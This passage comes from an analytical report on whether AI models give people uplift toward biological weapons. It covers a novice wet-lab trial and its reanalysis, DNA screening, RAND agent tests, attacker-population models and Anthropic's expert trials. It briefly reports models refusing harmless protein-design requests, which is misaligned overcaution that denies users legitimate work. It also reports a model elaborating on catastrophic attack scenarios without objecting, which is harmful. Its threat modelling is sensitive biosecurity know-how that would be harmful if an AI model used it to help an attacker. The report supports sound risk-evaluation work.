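| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 59% | 18% | 86% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

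Perhaps the paper means that other biologists had expected less. In any case, the largest failure was in cloning, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest of the three tasks and the one where AI would help most. Before starting the lab work, participants have to compare DNA sequences and decide which pieces fit together, which is done on a computer. A language model should have been most useful there, but the AI group did no better than the control group.

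The cell culture result fits Jia and colleagues' estimate that beginners can learn manual techniques in weeks without supervision. The median time to succeed at cell culture was about 45 days without AI and 31 days with it, although participants were working on other tasks at the same time.

Few people completed virus production, which is largely practical, and this is still some evidence that hands-on skill was the barrier. But the low figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because people could attempt the task only after succeeding at cell culture, and some of those who did had little time left. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, about a fifth of the control group and a quarter of the AI group went on to produce the virus.

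### Were the models too weak, or did people use them badly?

Joe Torres, another senior author, blames the models for at least part of the result. He told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The chat logs from the cloning task contain many errors of this kind, including wrong sequences and recommendations for unsuitable materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

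The participants may also have benefited less from the models than they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong with an experiment. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Righetti warns that the trial may therefore understate what people could do with more practice, or once other companies have built better tools around the models.

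People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures. This is only weak evidence against poor use being the main problem. Nobody assigned people to use AI a lot or a little, and someone whose cells kept dying would have had more questions to ask, which could hide a real benefit. The number of tokens also doesn't measure how well people used a model.

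It is hard to tell whether poor results come from a weak model or an unskilled user, because a model that answers only precise questions well will seem good to an expert but give a novice bad advice. Active Site's four hours of training were enough to cover general advice on asking questions, but not to teach the biology needed to ask precise ones.

All these explanations leave open where people went wrong. They may have made sensible choices and then failed at the bench, mainly for lack of hands-on skill, or they may have made bad choices that would have led to failure even with perfect technique.

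### SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis

To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the cloning task. SecureBio and RAND had the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The researchers focused on the step where participants chose DNA pieces from a supplied collection and decided how to join them, because people can do it entirely on a computer and a wrong choice makes success at the bench impossible.

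The original figures made choosing the right materials look easy. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Active Site counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Twelve people succeeded at the whole task, so only 21% of those 56 seemed able to do the laboratory work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. Active Site had counted them as correct because the right pieces were somewhere in the request. That is a bit like crediting someone with finding the right key when they have asked for the whole bunch. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt:

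| Stage of the cloning task, AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with the wrong method, so these 31 could not have succeeded however skilled they were at the bench. Another 17 made a workable choice and still failed. Bad choices therefore stopped more people at cloning than laboratory work did.

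This does a lot of damage to the simplest reading of the trial, that AI gave novices good advice and their hands let them down. It doesn't show that hands-on skill was unimportant. Even on the new count, 59% of those who made a workable choice failed, and most of the 12 who succeeded presumably had to learn a good deal of technique along the way. (Some of the 17 failures may also be due to bad advice about a later step, so they aren't all evidence about skill either.)

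Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate, because nobody can know how the other 31 people would have done if they had made the right choices. They might well have done worse than the 29 who did, since someone careful enough to pick the right pieces is probably also careful at the bench.

Looking only at each person's last attempt could also raise the figure. Someone might have chosen correctly, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the choice and switched to a bad one. The reanalysis would count that person as having failed to choose correctly, although the original problem was practical. Knowing how often this happened would require checking every attempt.

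These figures cover only the group that had AI, so they also don't show whether it made people's choices better or worse. Active Site had found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but it used the same generous count. Applying the stricter count to the control group's notebooks would show whether the models misled people or merely failed to help them.

Staff at SecureBio and RAND did the re-coding. They had helped design the trial, so they knew it well, but people at both organisations had already argued that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overrated. The re-coding sounds reasonable, and notebook records are less open to interpretation than the quality of a plan, but it would be good for somebody with no stake in the argument to repeat it.

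The trial team doesn't seem to have replied to the reanalysis in public. They probably wouldn't dispute its central point, since they reported that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and Torres said much the same in May. They might object to its emphasis, because they never claimed that hands-on skill alone explained the result and suggested both weak advice and inexperienced users as possible reasons. The reanalysis adds a rough estimate of the size of one of those problems.

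### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find greater uplift because newer models avoid several of the mistakes older models made. Torres told Hindustan Times that the latest models appear less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 people would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the control group, an uplift of nearly 1.8 times, or 14 percentage points, with no improvement in hands-on skill. This estimate is probably too high, because the 41% probably is, but it shows that a null result from 2025 can't be assumed to hold for a model that gives better advice.

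The estimate covers one task. People using a model that was excellent at choosing pieces of DNA might still be unable to produce the virus, in which case success at the full set of core tasks would hardly change. Better answers on a screen have already failed once to predict how well novices would perform in a laboratory, so it would be a mistake to assume that they will now.

Nobody seems to have published results from a wet-lab trial of 2026 models yet, but one is probably coming. In May, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in the year. *Active Site*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes a project that will use chat logs, notebooks and surveys from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". Active Site's job advertisement *Synthetic Biology Associate* offered people 16 weeks of laboratory work between March and July 2026, at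 25 hours a week, assembling genes with the help of AI.

The advertisement doesn't mention a trial, so the work may be something else. If it is the new study, participants had about 400 hours instead of 156. More people would probably finish, which would help with the lack of statistical power. The extra time would also make the two trials harder to compare, because either it or better models could explain a higher success rate. A new control group would deal with that problem for measuring uplift, but not for comparing how people used the old and new models.

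Active Site's first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. In the six months it took to publish the results, developers released four new frontier models with better biological capabilities. Righetti proposes running a trial about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still reliable. He points out that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly straightforward once the participants are there.

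A useful version would compare a group using mid-2025 models, if they are still available, with a group using the newest ones, and give both the same training and time. If the newer models helped more people complete the cloning, the old models' mistakes would probably explain much of the 2025 result. The researchers could also follow the Los Alamos team's advice and let people attempt virus production even if their cell culture had failed. They would then see many more attempts at the practical work, and fewer participants' hands-on skills would go untested.

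## Access to laboratories, materials and automation

Active Site's participants struggled even though somebody else had paid for the laboratory, stocked it and maintained the machines. An attacker would have to arrange all of that. If most attackers couldn't, a chatbot that taught them excellent technique would change little. But some things that used to require a large institution are now much easier to get, and robots may eventually do part of the manual work.

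### What access includes

Access is everything an attempt needs apart from knowledge and skill: premises, equipment, materials, money, time and the ability to go unnoticed. One way to separate it from skill is to consider whether an expert would also fail in the same position. When someone fails to bake bread in a particular kitchen, the kitchen is the problem if a master baker would fail there too, but the person lacked skill or information if the baker would succeed.

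Freedom from notice is the least obvious part of access, and it tends to conflict with the other parts. A graduate student in microbiology has excellent equipment but works among colleagues who know what it is for. Someone working alone avoids being observed by such colleagues but also lacks a stockroom. Most people who graduate in biology each year have presumably worked in a teaching laboratory and used its premises and equipment, but seldom unobserved. Whether they "have access" therefore depends on which part of access is meant.

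### Is access the binding limit?

Olvera argues that access to laboratories is at least one of the main limits. Laboratory equipment breaks, drifts and needs maintenance. An ordinary laboratory can call a technician and order parts, but a secret one risks exposure each time it does so. Biological materials also spoil, so a delay that would only annoy a university researcher can ruin a secret project. A language model can explain these problems but doesn't remove them. Olvera also cites military research that identifies access to equipment as a primary factor limiting attempts by non-state groups.

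Part of her argument is about skill, since colleagues in an ordinary laboratory also help to notice when a machine has drifted. Access was also not sufficient for past weapons programmes. The American and Soviet programmes and Aum Shinrikyo had far better access than a lone attacker would, yet they mostly got poor results. Lack of access could still stop most individuals, who have far less money, long before their lack of skill becomes relevant. So the bottleneck may be access for a lone attacker and skill for a state.

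The opposing argument is that access has become much easier. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, notes that ordering synthetic DNA online has given small teams capabilities that only major institutions used to have. Community laboratories give amateurs a place to work, and benchtop synthesizers let smaller groups make DNA in their own laboratories. The Los Alamos researchers also think that people of modest means can get ordinary equipment and reagents.

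These trends have helped legitimate users more than they would help an attacker. A small company cares about cost and equipment, and doesn't mind if people know what it is doing. Community laboratories have other members and staff, and commercial services keep records of their customers. Both make access cheaper but do much less to help users avoid notice, which only a wrongdoer needs. Olvera and the Los Alamos team may therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the team ran a routine procedure with harmless bacteria, while Olvera is describing a long, secret project with dangerous material.

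### Why the trials can't settle it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* did not test whether participants could acquire materials or set up a laboratory. That was sensible for a study of skill, because many participants might otherwise never have started the lab work. Its success rates therefore describe people who already have access to a laboratory and materials, and nobody knows what share of would-be attackers have that access.

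How much this matters depends on how a developer expresses uplift. Suppose that a trial finds that AI raises success from 5% to 15% among people with a laboratory. The figures below show what happens among everyone who tries, if only some of them get access and AI doesn't help them get it:

| Share who get access | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift as a ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
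|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the trial) | 5% | 15% | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3 | 1 |

The ratio is the same in every row, while the number of extra successes falls a hundredfold. A threshold expressed as a ratio therefore ignores access altogether, and a threshold expressed as a difference can't be applied outside the trial without an estimate of access. (The sums assume that people who get access are no more able than people who don't. In reality they are probably more capable, so both the base rate and the uplift among them could differ from the trial's.)

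### RAND's tests of AI agents

In 2026 RAND published two reports that tested AI agents on the equipment and software that attackers might need. AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using other programs.

The first, RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), tested whether agents could get from a computer design towards a physical piece of DNA. According to a scientist's summary, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), RAND gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simulated controls for a benchtop synthesizer. The agents had to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for part of a virus.

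All eight models produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts, but those released before GPT-5 consistently made a mistake that would have stopped the pieces from fitting together. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it, and their designs reliably met all the criteria, including review by experts. RAND also had one harmless design, produced by an agent using the older model o3, made and tested in a laboratory. The agent's written procedure needed only minor changes, and the bacteria that received the DNA glowed green, which showed that the design worked in living cells.

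This is better evidence than a quiz score, though it is a single success with a very well-studied protein. Four of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every request that involved the virus. Two also refused about half of the requests about the harmless protein, so their caution would hinder some ordinary users. RAND made no serious attempt to get past the refusals and warns against treating them as effective protection. The study covered only one way of assembling DNA and didn't test what a person and an agent could do together.

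The test provides little evidence about access, although its full title includes the word "acquisition". The agents already had access to a machine's controls, and the people who did the laboratory work already had a laboratory. RAND found that newer models can supply much of the expertise needed to operate a machine once somebody has one.

The second report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), studied specialised biological software that usually takes expertise to use, such as programs that design proteins. It first tested seven models with questions about which program suited a given job. Many scored around 80% when a question only described a function, but many scored between roughly 30% and 70% on questions set within a realistic design problem.

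Refusals explain only part of that drop, since models that answered nearly everything also did worse. But Lee and colleagues wrote separate questions for the two sets, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the added context. The 80% is impressive either way, because the multiple-choice version offered 53 programs and a random guess would rarely be right.

The agents then tried to operate two programs. Their overall approach was mostly reasonable, but a single data-handling mistake often spoiled the result. Their reliability varied with the protein, and giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help. Lee and colleagues think the test may underestimate the risk, because each agent worked from one prompt with nobody to correct small mistakes.

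The study by Lee and colleagues has other limits as evidence about uplift. It had no human participants for comparison. It also excluded obtaining and setting up the software, which removed the access problem much as the wet-lab trials did. All the work took place on computers, and nobody checked whether the proteins would function. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project. Lee and colleagues tested each program separately, so their results can't confirm or refute that.

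The second report does suggest one way AI could reduce the need for access. Software-generated designs currently need extensive filtering and laboratory testing, because many don't work. A team has to test about 1,000 designs on average to find a good one if one in 1,000 works, but only about ten if one in ten works. Better software would save bench time, materials and money, as it is already expected to do for drug companies. Lee and colleagues expect overall risk to rise as the tools need fewer attempts. For now, though, the need for testing means access still limits what anyone can do with a design.

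### Automation

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a routine cloning procedure using harmless DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model used these to propose further changes. The best combination produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

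The 79-fold figure compares two procedures. Professionals carried out both, and there was no control group of scientists trying to improve the procedure without AI, so the figure doesn't measure uplift in the sense of the novice trials. Many of the promising changes also looked weaker when the scientists repeated them, although the final result held up in three repeat experiments. The result is good evidence that a model can improve a laboratory method, but it doesn't show that a model can teach a beginner laboratory skills such as pipetting.

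In a smaller part of the project that is more relevant to the bottleneck dispute, Red Queen Bio and a company called Robot on Rails built a robot that carries out procedures written in plain English. People and the robot each ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements to it. The improvement raised the yield 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did. The robot's results therefore showed which procedure was better almost as well as the scientists' results did.

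In absolute terms the robot did much worse, producing about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria. OpenAI attributes this to factors such as imprecise liquid handling and the nuances of handling cells, which sound very much like tacit knowledge. A tenth is plenty if a procedure normally gives 500 colonies, but if it normally gives five, the robot would average half a colony and would get none about 60% of the time if the counts varied randomly. A robot like this could replace a person's hands on forgiving tasks well before delicate ones.

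If later robots close that gap, access will replace skill as the barrier, because a person who can't do the bench work will need a robot, or permission to use someone else's, instead of practice. A model that coaches beginners poorly could then matter a great deal if it writes good instructions for machines, and a trial of novices working by hand would not detect this.

Replacing manual skill with robots might improve security, because a robot, unlike a skill, can be confiscated, and its owner can decide who uses it and record what it does. But it might also weaken security, because whoever controls an existing robot can use it without spending the months or years needed to acquire the skill. The robot in this project had been optimised for variants of one cloning procedure, so robots still seem some way from replacing manual laboratory work in general.

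### Supplier screening as an outside condition

Companies that make synthetic DNA can already exercise this kind of control by checking what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before they supply it. Many do this screening voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June 2026 letter asking American legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. One reason they give is that AI could "meaningfully erode" the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors.

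AI companies benefit if another industry carries part of the burden. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation too. The reasoning is also sound, because controls on materials become more valuable if knowledge is becoming easier to obtain.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by a federal standards institute, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The synthesizers must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NTI notes that the government must review it at least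 every four years.

Congress is also considering bills, one of which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

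Access to laboratories, materials and automation affects how dangerous an AI model is, even if the model stays the same. In the table above, suppose that better screening reduces the share of people who get access from 10% to 1%. The extra successes per 1,000 people fall from ten to one. If cheap automation later raises the share to 50%, they rise to 50. The developer could run the same trial each time and get the same threefold uplift. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes a strategy for reducing the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons while leaving room for legitimate research. Screening could be one layer of such a strategy.

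It is less clear whether a developer should set a higher threshold because screening exists. If the threshold is meant to track real harm, good screening is a reason to tolerate somewhat more capable models. But the developer doesn't run the screening, can't easily check how well it works, and has no say over whether a later government keeps it. A footnote to Anthropic's CB-2 definition fixes the AI models in its comparison at those of 2023, but not how hard it is to get into a laboratory or buy materials. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards when these conditions change, but one that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so its judgment about access to laboratories and materials has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

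## Whose uplift counts: novices, trained biologists or expert teams

People differ in their knowledge, skill and access to a laboratory. A novice may lack all three. A biologist with a PhD may have the skill and a laboratory, and lack only specialist knowledge of organisms they have never handled. A government team may have all three, in which case AI could help it mainly with new ideas. A developer who sets an uplift threshold therefore also has to choose a reference user, the kind of person whose success counts.

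### One model, three users

Even a model that helps everyone equally can be above a threshold for one user and below it for another. Suppose that a person's chance of finishing a project follows the S-shaped curve from item response theory, and that a model adds one unit to everyone's ability. With made-up starting points, the results look like this:

| User | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
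|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.6 | 2.9 points |
| Trained biologist | 38% | 62% | 1.6 | 24 points |
| Government team | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 1.1 points |

If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the model crosses it only for the novice. If the threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points, the model crosses it only for the biologist. The government team hardly benefits from the model, because it would almost certainly have succeeded without it.

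Real models probably don't help everyone equally. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to test Claude Mythos Preview, and several independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One of them warned that this may be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

### Expert uplift as an early warning

Some people who work on biosecurity want developers to focus on uplift to experts, because they expect experts to benefit first. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and has the skill to act on a good one. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have had dangerous help for a year or more, so a developer who waits for that trial could add safeguards too late. Some past attackers had training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI suspected an anthrax researcher of the 2001 anthrax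 attacks in the United States.

The evidence that experts benefit first is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 helped biologists with PhDs more than it helped students, though the two groups used different versions of it. Anthropic's testers gave Mythos Preview a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Novices in Active Site's trial showed no measurable gain on the core tasks, but they used older models. On written tests, novices may benefit more than experts, since AI more than tripled novices' accuracy and experts have less room to improve.

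A warning can also come too early to be useful. Anthropic acknowledges that, on a very literal reading of CB-2 as it then stood, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help" by making them more productive. A warning triggered by any such help would already have gone off. To use expert uplift as a warning, a developer would need to know roughly how far novices lag behind experts, and nobody seems to have tested both groups on the same laboratory tasks with successive models.

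Many experts, such as virologists, could finish a project without AI, so a model that saves them six months doesn't add a success. But saving time could still matter, because people give up. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports a survey that asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters how long would-be attackers would persevere. They typically estimated that about 15% would keep going for six months and 5% for a year. If so, a model that cut a one-year project to six months would triple the number of people who finished it. Righetti's case studies of past plots suggest that attackers may be more persistent, with 5% to 45% lasting a year, which would make the time saved less important.

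### Group size, ability and intent

Novices vastly outnumber experts, so a small uplift among novices might produce more attacks than a large one among experts. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to weigh numbers against ability. An attacker in the model has to complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, which is roughly their resources and ability. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak attackers are much more common than strong ones.

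Sandberg and Nelson find that an attack, if one occurred, would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps required falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step does the most to limit who can succeed.

The number of steps in an attack affects whether weak or strong attackers pose the greater danger. Suppose that 100,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and that ten strong attackers each have a 90% chance. With seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 among the weak attackers and 4.8 among the strong ones. With four steps, it is 10 and 6.6. An AI model that reliably completed three of the seven steps for its user would therefore make weak attackers the source of most expected successes. A model that instead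 doubled the weak attackers' chance at each of the seven steps would multiply their expected successes by 128, but only to about 1.3.

Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak attackers together pose most of the danger. That fits their result for short chains but not for long ones. Montague thinks that developing a biological agent with very serious consequences would take a large research programme, and he wants intelligence agencies to look for the traces such a programme leaves. If he is right, governments have a reasonable chance of finding expert teams without relying on AI safeguards, and those safeguards may matter more against individuals than against expert teams.

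Sandberg and Nelson's model shows how these factors interact but doesn't include estimates of how many people belong to each group. Righetti builds on it with estimates for lone attackers and very small groups. He multiplies the size of each group by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also succeed outside test conditions, and the share who would try in a given year. He then imagines an AI model that raises laboratory success among people with STEM bachelor's degrees by 10 percentage points and is also good at planning attacks.

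| Group | Number of people | Laboratory success now | Laboratory success with AI | Share of risk now | Share of risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 74% | 21% |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 18% |

The last two columns are products of Righetti's central estimates, so they match his simulations only roughly. (They treat 67% and 26% as the shares who would succeed outside test conditions. One of his tables labels these figures as the shares who would be stopped, but his totals don't work on that reading.)

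These numbers give some support to both sides of the argument about experts. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the current risk from lone attackers, but people with bachelor's degrees would account for most of it if a model helped them as much as Righetti imagines. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with most of the increase coming from people without PhDs. A threshold based on people with basic technical backgrounds would therefore cover the group behind most of this large increase, but might miss a smaller, earlier one among PhDs.

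The PhDs at the top of the table fall between Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. A lone biologist with a PhD has much more than the basic technical background in CB-1, but lacks the colleagues and funding of the teams in CB-2. A model could give such a person the one piece of specialist advice they lacked, even if it couldn't coach an undergraduate or replace a world-leading expert.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how many people would try. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million PhDs would try in a given year, ten times the rate for people with bachelor's degrees, partly because PhDs are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. At these rates, one extra percentage point of laboratory success among people with bachelor's degrees adds as much risk as about five points among PhDs. But his range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 in a million, and at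 the top of that range, a point among PhDs would add about twice as much risk as a point among people with bachelor's degrees. Uplift trials don't measure intent, so they can't show which group matters more.

### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists

The most direct evidence about trained biologists comes from Anthropic's system cards. In the trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons or biodefence expertise had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for making a known but difficult virus. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical items, and failing any one of these would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. An earlier trial compared ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 with a control group of eleven.

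| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, averaging 0.64 against 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7 or a gain of 27 percentage points. In the Opus 4.5 trial the ratio was about 1.97. If both ratios compare the same kind of score, the newer model produced less uplift even though its users made fewer critical errors. A developer with a threshold of 1.8 would have concluded that Opus 4.5 had crossed it and Mythos Preview had not. With control groups this small, a few unusually good or bad participants could account for the difference. The Opus 4.5 groups also had four days instead of three, which might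 be why they did better than people using the newer Opus 4.6.

These scores are marks for written work, not success rates. No participant in any group produced a complete protocol, so the uplift in viable protocols was zero. The best protocols written with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had two critical failures, and almost all the others had at least four.

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. If people failed each of the 18 items independently, an average of 1.8 would mean that about 15% of protocols had no critical failures. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 would mean about 0.7%, compared with 0.03% for the Opus 4.6 group's average of 6.6. So the share of protocols with no critical failures could rise many times over between the two models and still leave nearly everyone with a protocol that wouldn't work. The true figure for Mythos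 Preview was probably lower than 0.7%, because few people had under four failures, which suggests that most of them failed the same hard items.

In five runs with extra tools and no biologist, Mythos Preview did about as well as the biologists who used it, which also bears on the argument about early warning. If a biologist's training adds so little, a novice could presumably get a similar protocol by leaving the work to the model, and experts would have little head start over novices in producing one. Experts would still be better placed to notice the remaining errors and carry out the procedure. Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and successful execution.

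Anthropic had labelled the Opus 4.5 trial as a test for ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3. It lists the Mythos Preview trial under known weapons, the subject of CB-1, although CB-1 describes people with much less training than the participants had. PhD-level biologists are a reasonable stand-in for those people when the result is negative, because if biologists can't write a viable protocol with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the biologists might have succeeded by correcting mistakes that someone with less training wouldn't notice. Trials with experts are therefore better suited to ruling out uplift for novices, but showing that a model helps novices requires a trial with novices.

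In a separate trial on new weapons, ten biologists with the same kind of background each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged the plans and found none that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Some participants proposed ideas that couldn't work, and the model elaborated on them without objecting. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model strengthens abilities people already have. But Anthropic also holds that experts can produce workable plans without the model, so the specialists' success is weak evidence of uplift.

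For expert teams, a test by Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, may be more informative than a written plan. Participants were given a small set of measurements and had to predict how RNA sequences would function and design better ones. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of the 57 skilled human participants on both tasks, and above the 90th percentile on prediction. It was below the best human's score on each task. A well-staffed team that lacked this skill could benefit considerably, even if the model were useless to someone working alone.

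Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, a later model, did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic was more concerned about Mythos 5 in June, as its warning about well-resourced attackers shows. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether its models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. The reviewers want Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. That seems right, because groups of six to twelve people can reveal a large effect but can't reliably show whether one model helps experts somewhat more than another.

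### The missing laboratory trial

Nobody seems to have published a controlled wet-lab trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists. Participants in Anthropic's studies wrote documents or worked on computers. OpenAI's cloning experiment had professionals working in the lab but no control group. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, which might fill part of the gap.

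In his essay for METR, Righetti warns that trials testing whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be much harder to run than the novice trial. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and work that could be misused needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

A first trial could avoid some of these problems by giving individual biologists difficult but harmless tasks. Experts differ so much in experience that two small groups might be unequal to begin with. Each person could instead do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in varied order, so that researchers compare people with themselves. If a person's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, 15 people would give about as precise an estimate as 100 people split into two groups, provided that what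 they learned on the first task didn't affect the second. Researchers would need to record time as well as success, because experts may finish most tasks either way. They could also give novices the same tasks and models to get a first measurement of how far novices lag behind.

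## What forecasters predicted and how far they changed their minds

In August 2025, as its trial of novices' laboratory skill was ending, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Parry and colleagues at the institute then surveyed 77 people: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity specialists and 30 superforecasters, whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Before seeing the results, everyone predicted how many novices would succeed at all three core tasks with and without AI, and estimated the risk of a large outbreak. Three months later, most answered again, this time knowing the results.

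### Predictions about the trial

Most people expected novices to do better than they did, and expected AI to help more than it did:

| Median prediction | Internet only | With AI | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 point |

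The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. (The last two columns compare medians, so they needn't match what any one person predicted.)

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated the base rate. They thought 30% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the true figure. They expected a modest uplift, and their ratio was closer to the truth than the twofold increase the superforecasters predicted. As a group, the virologists put the barrier lower than anyone else did, which is surprising from people who do this work for a living. They may have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, or been thinking of students they had taught, who had someone to ask for help.

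The virologists' poor showing is easy to overstate because there were only 17 of them. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between the virologists and everyone else on either prediction (p = 0.179 without AI and p = 0.065 with it). When the researchers randomly redrew their sample many times, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call that order robust, which seems slightly too strong. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a broader check of the institute's forecasts, found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions, so the virologists' result is weak evidence that experts in general forecast badly.

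The forecasters' optimism is less surprising. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments.

### Estimated risk before and after

For the outbreak question, forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Accidents count as well as attacks, so a leak from a well-run government laboratory would qualify.

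The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

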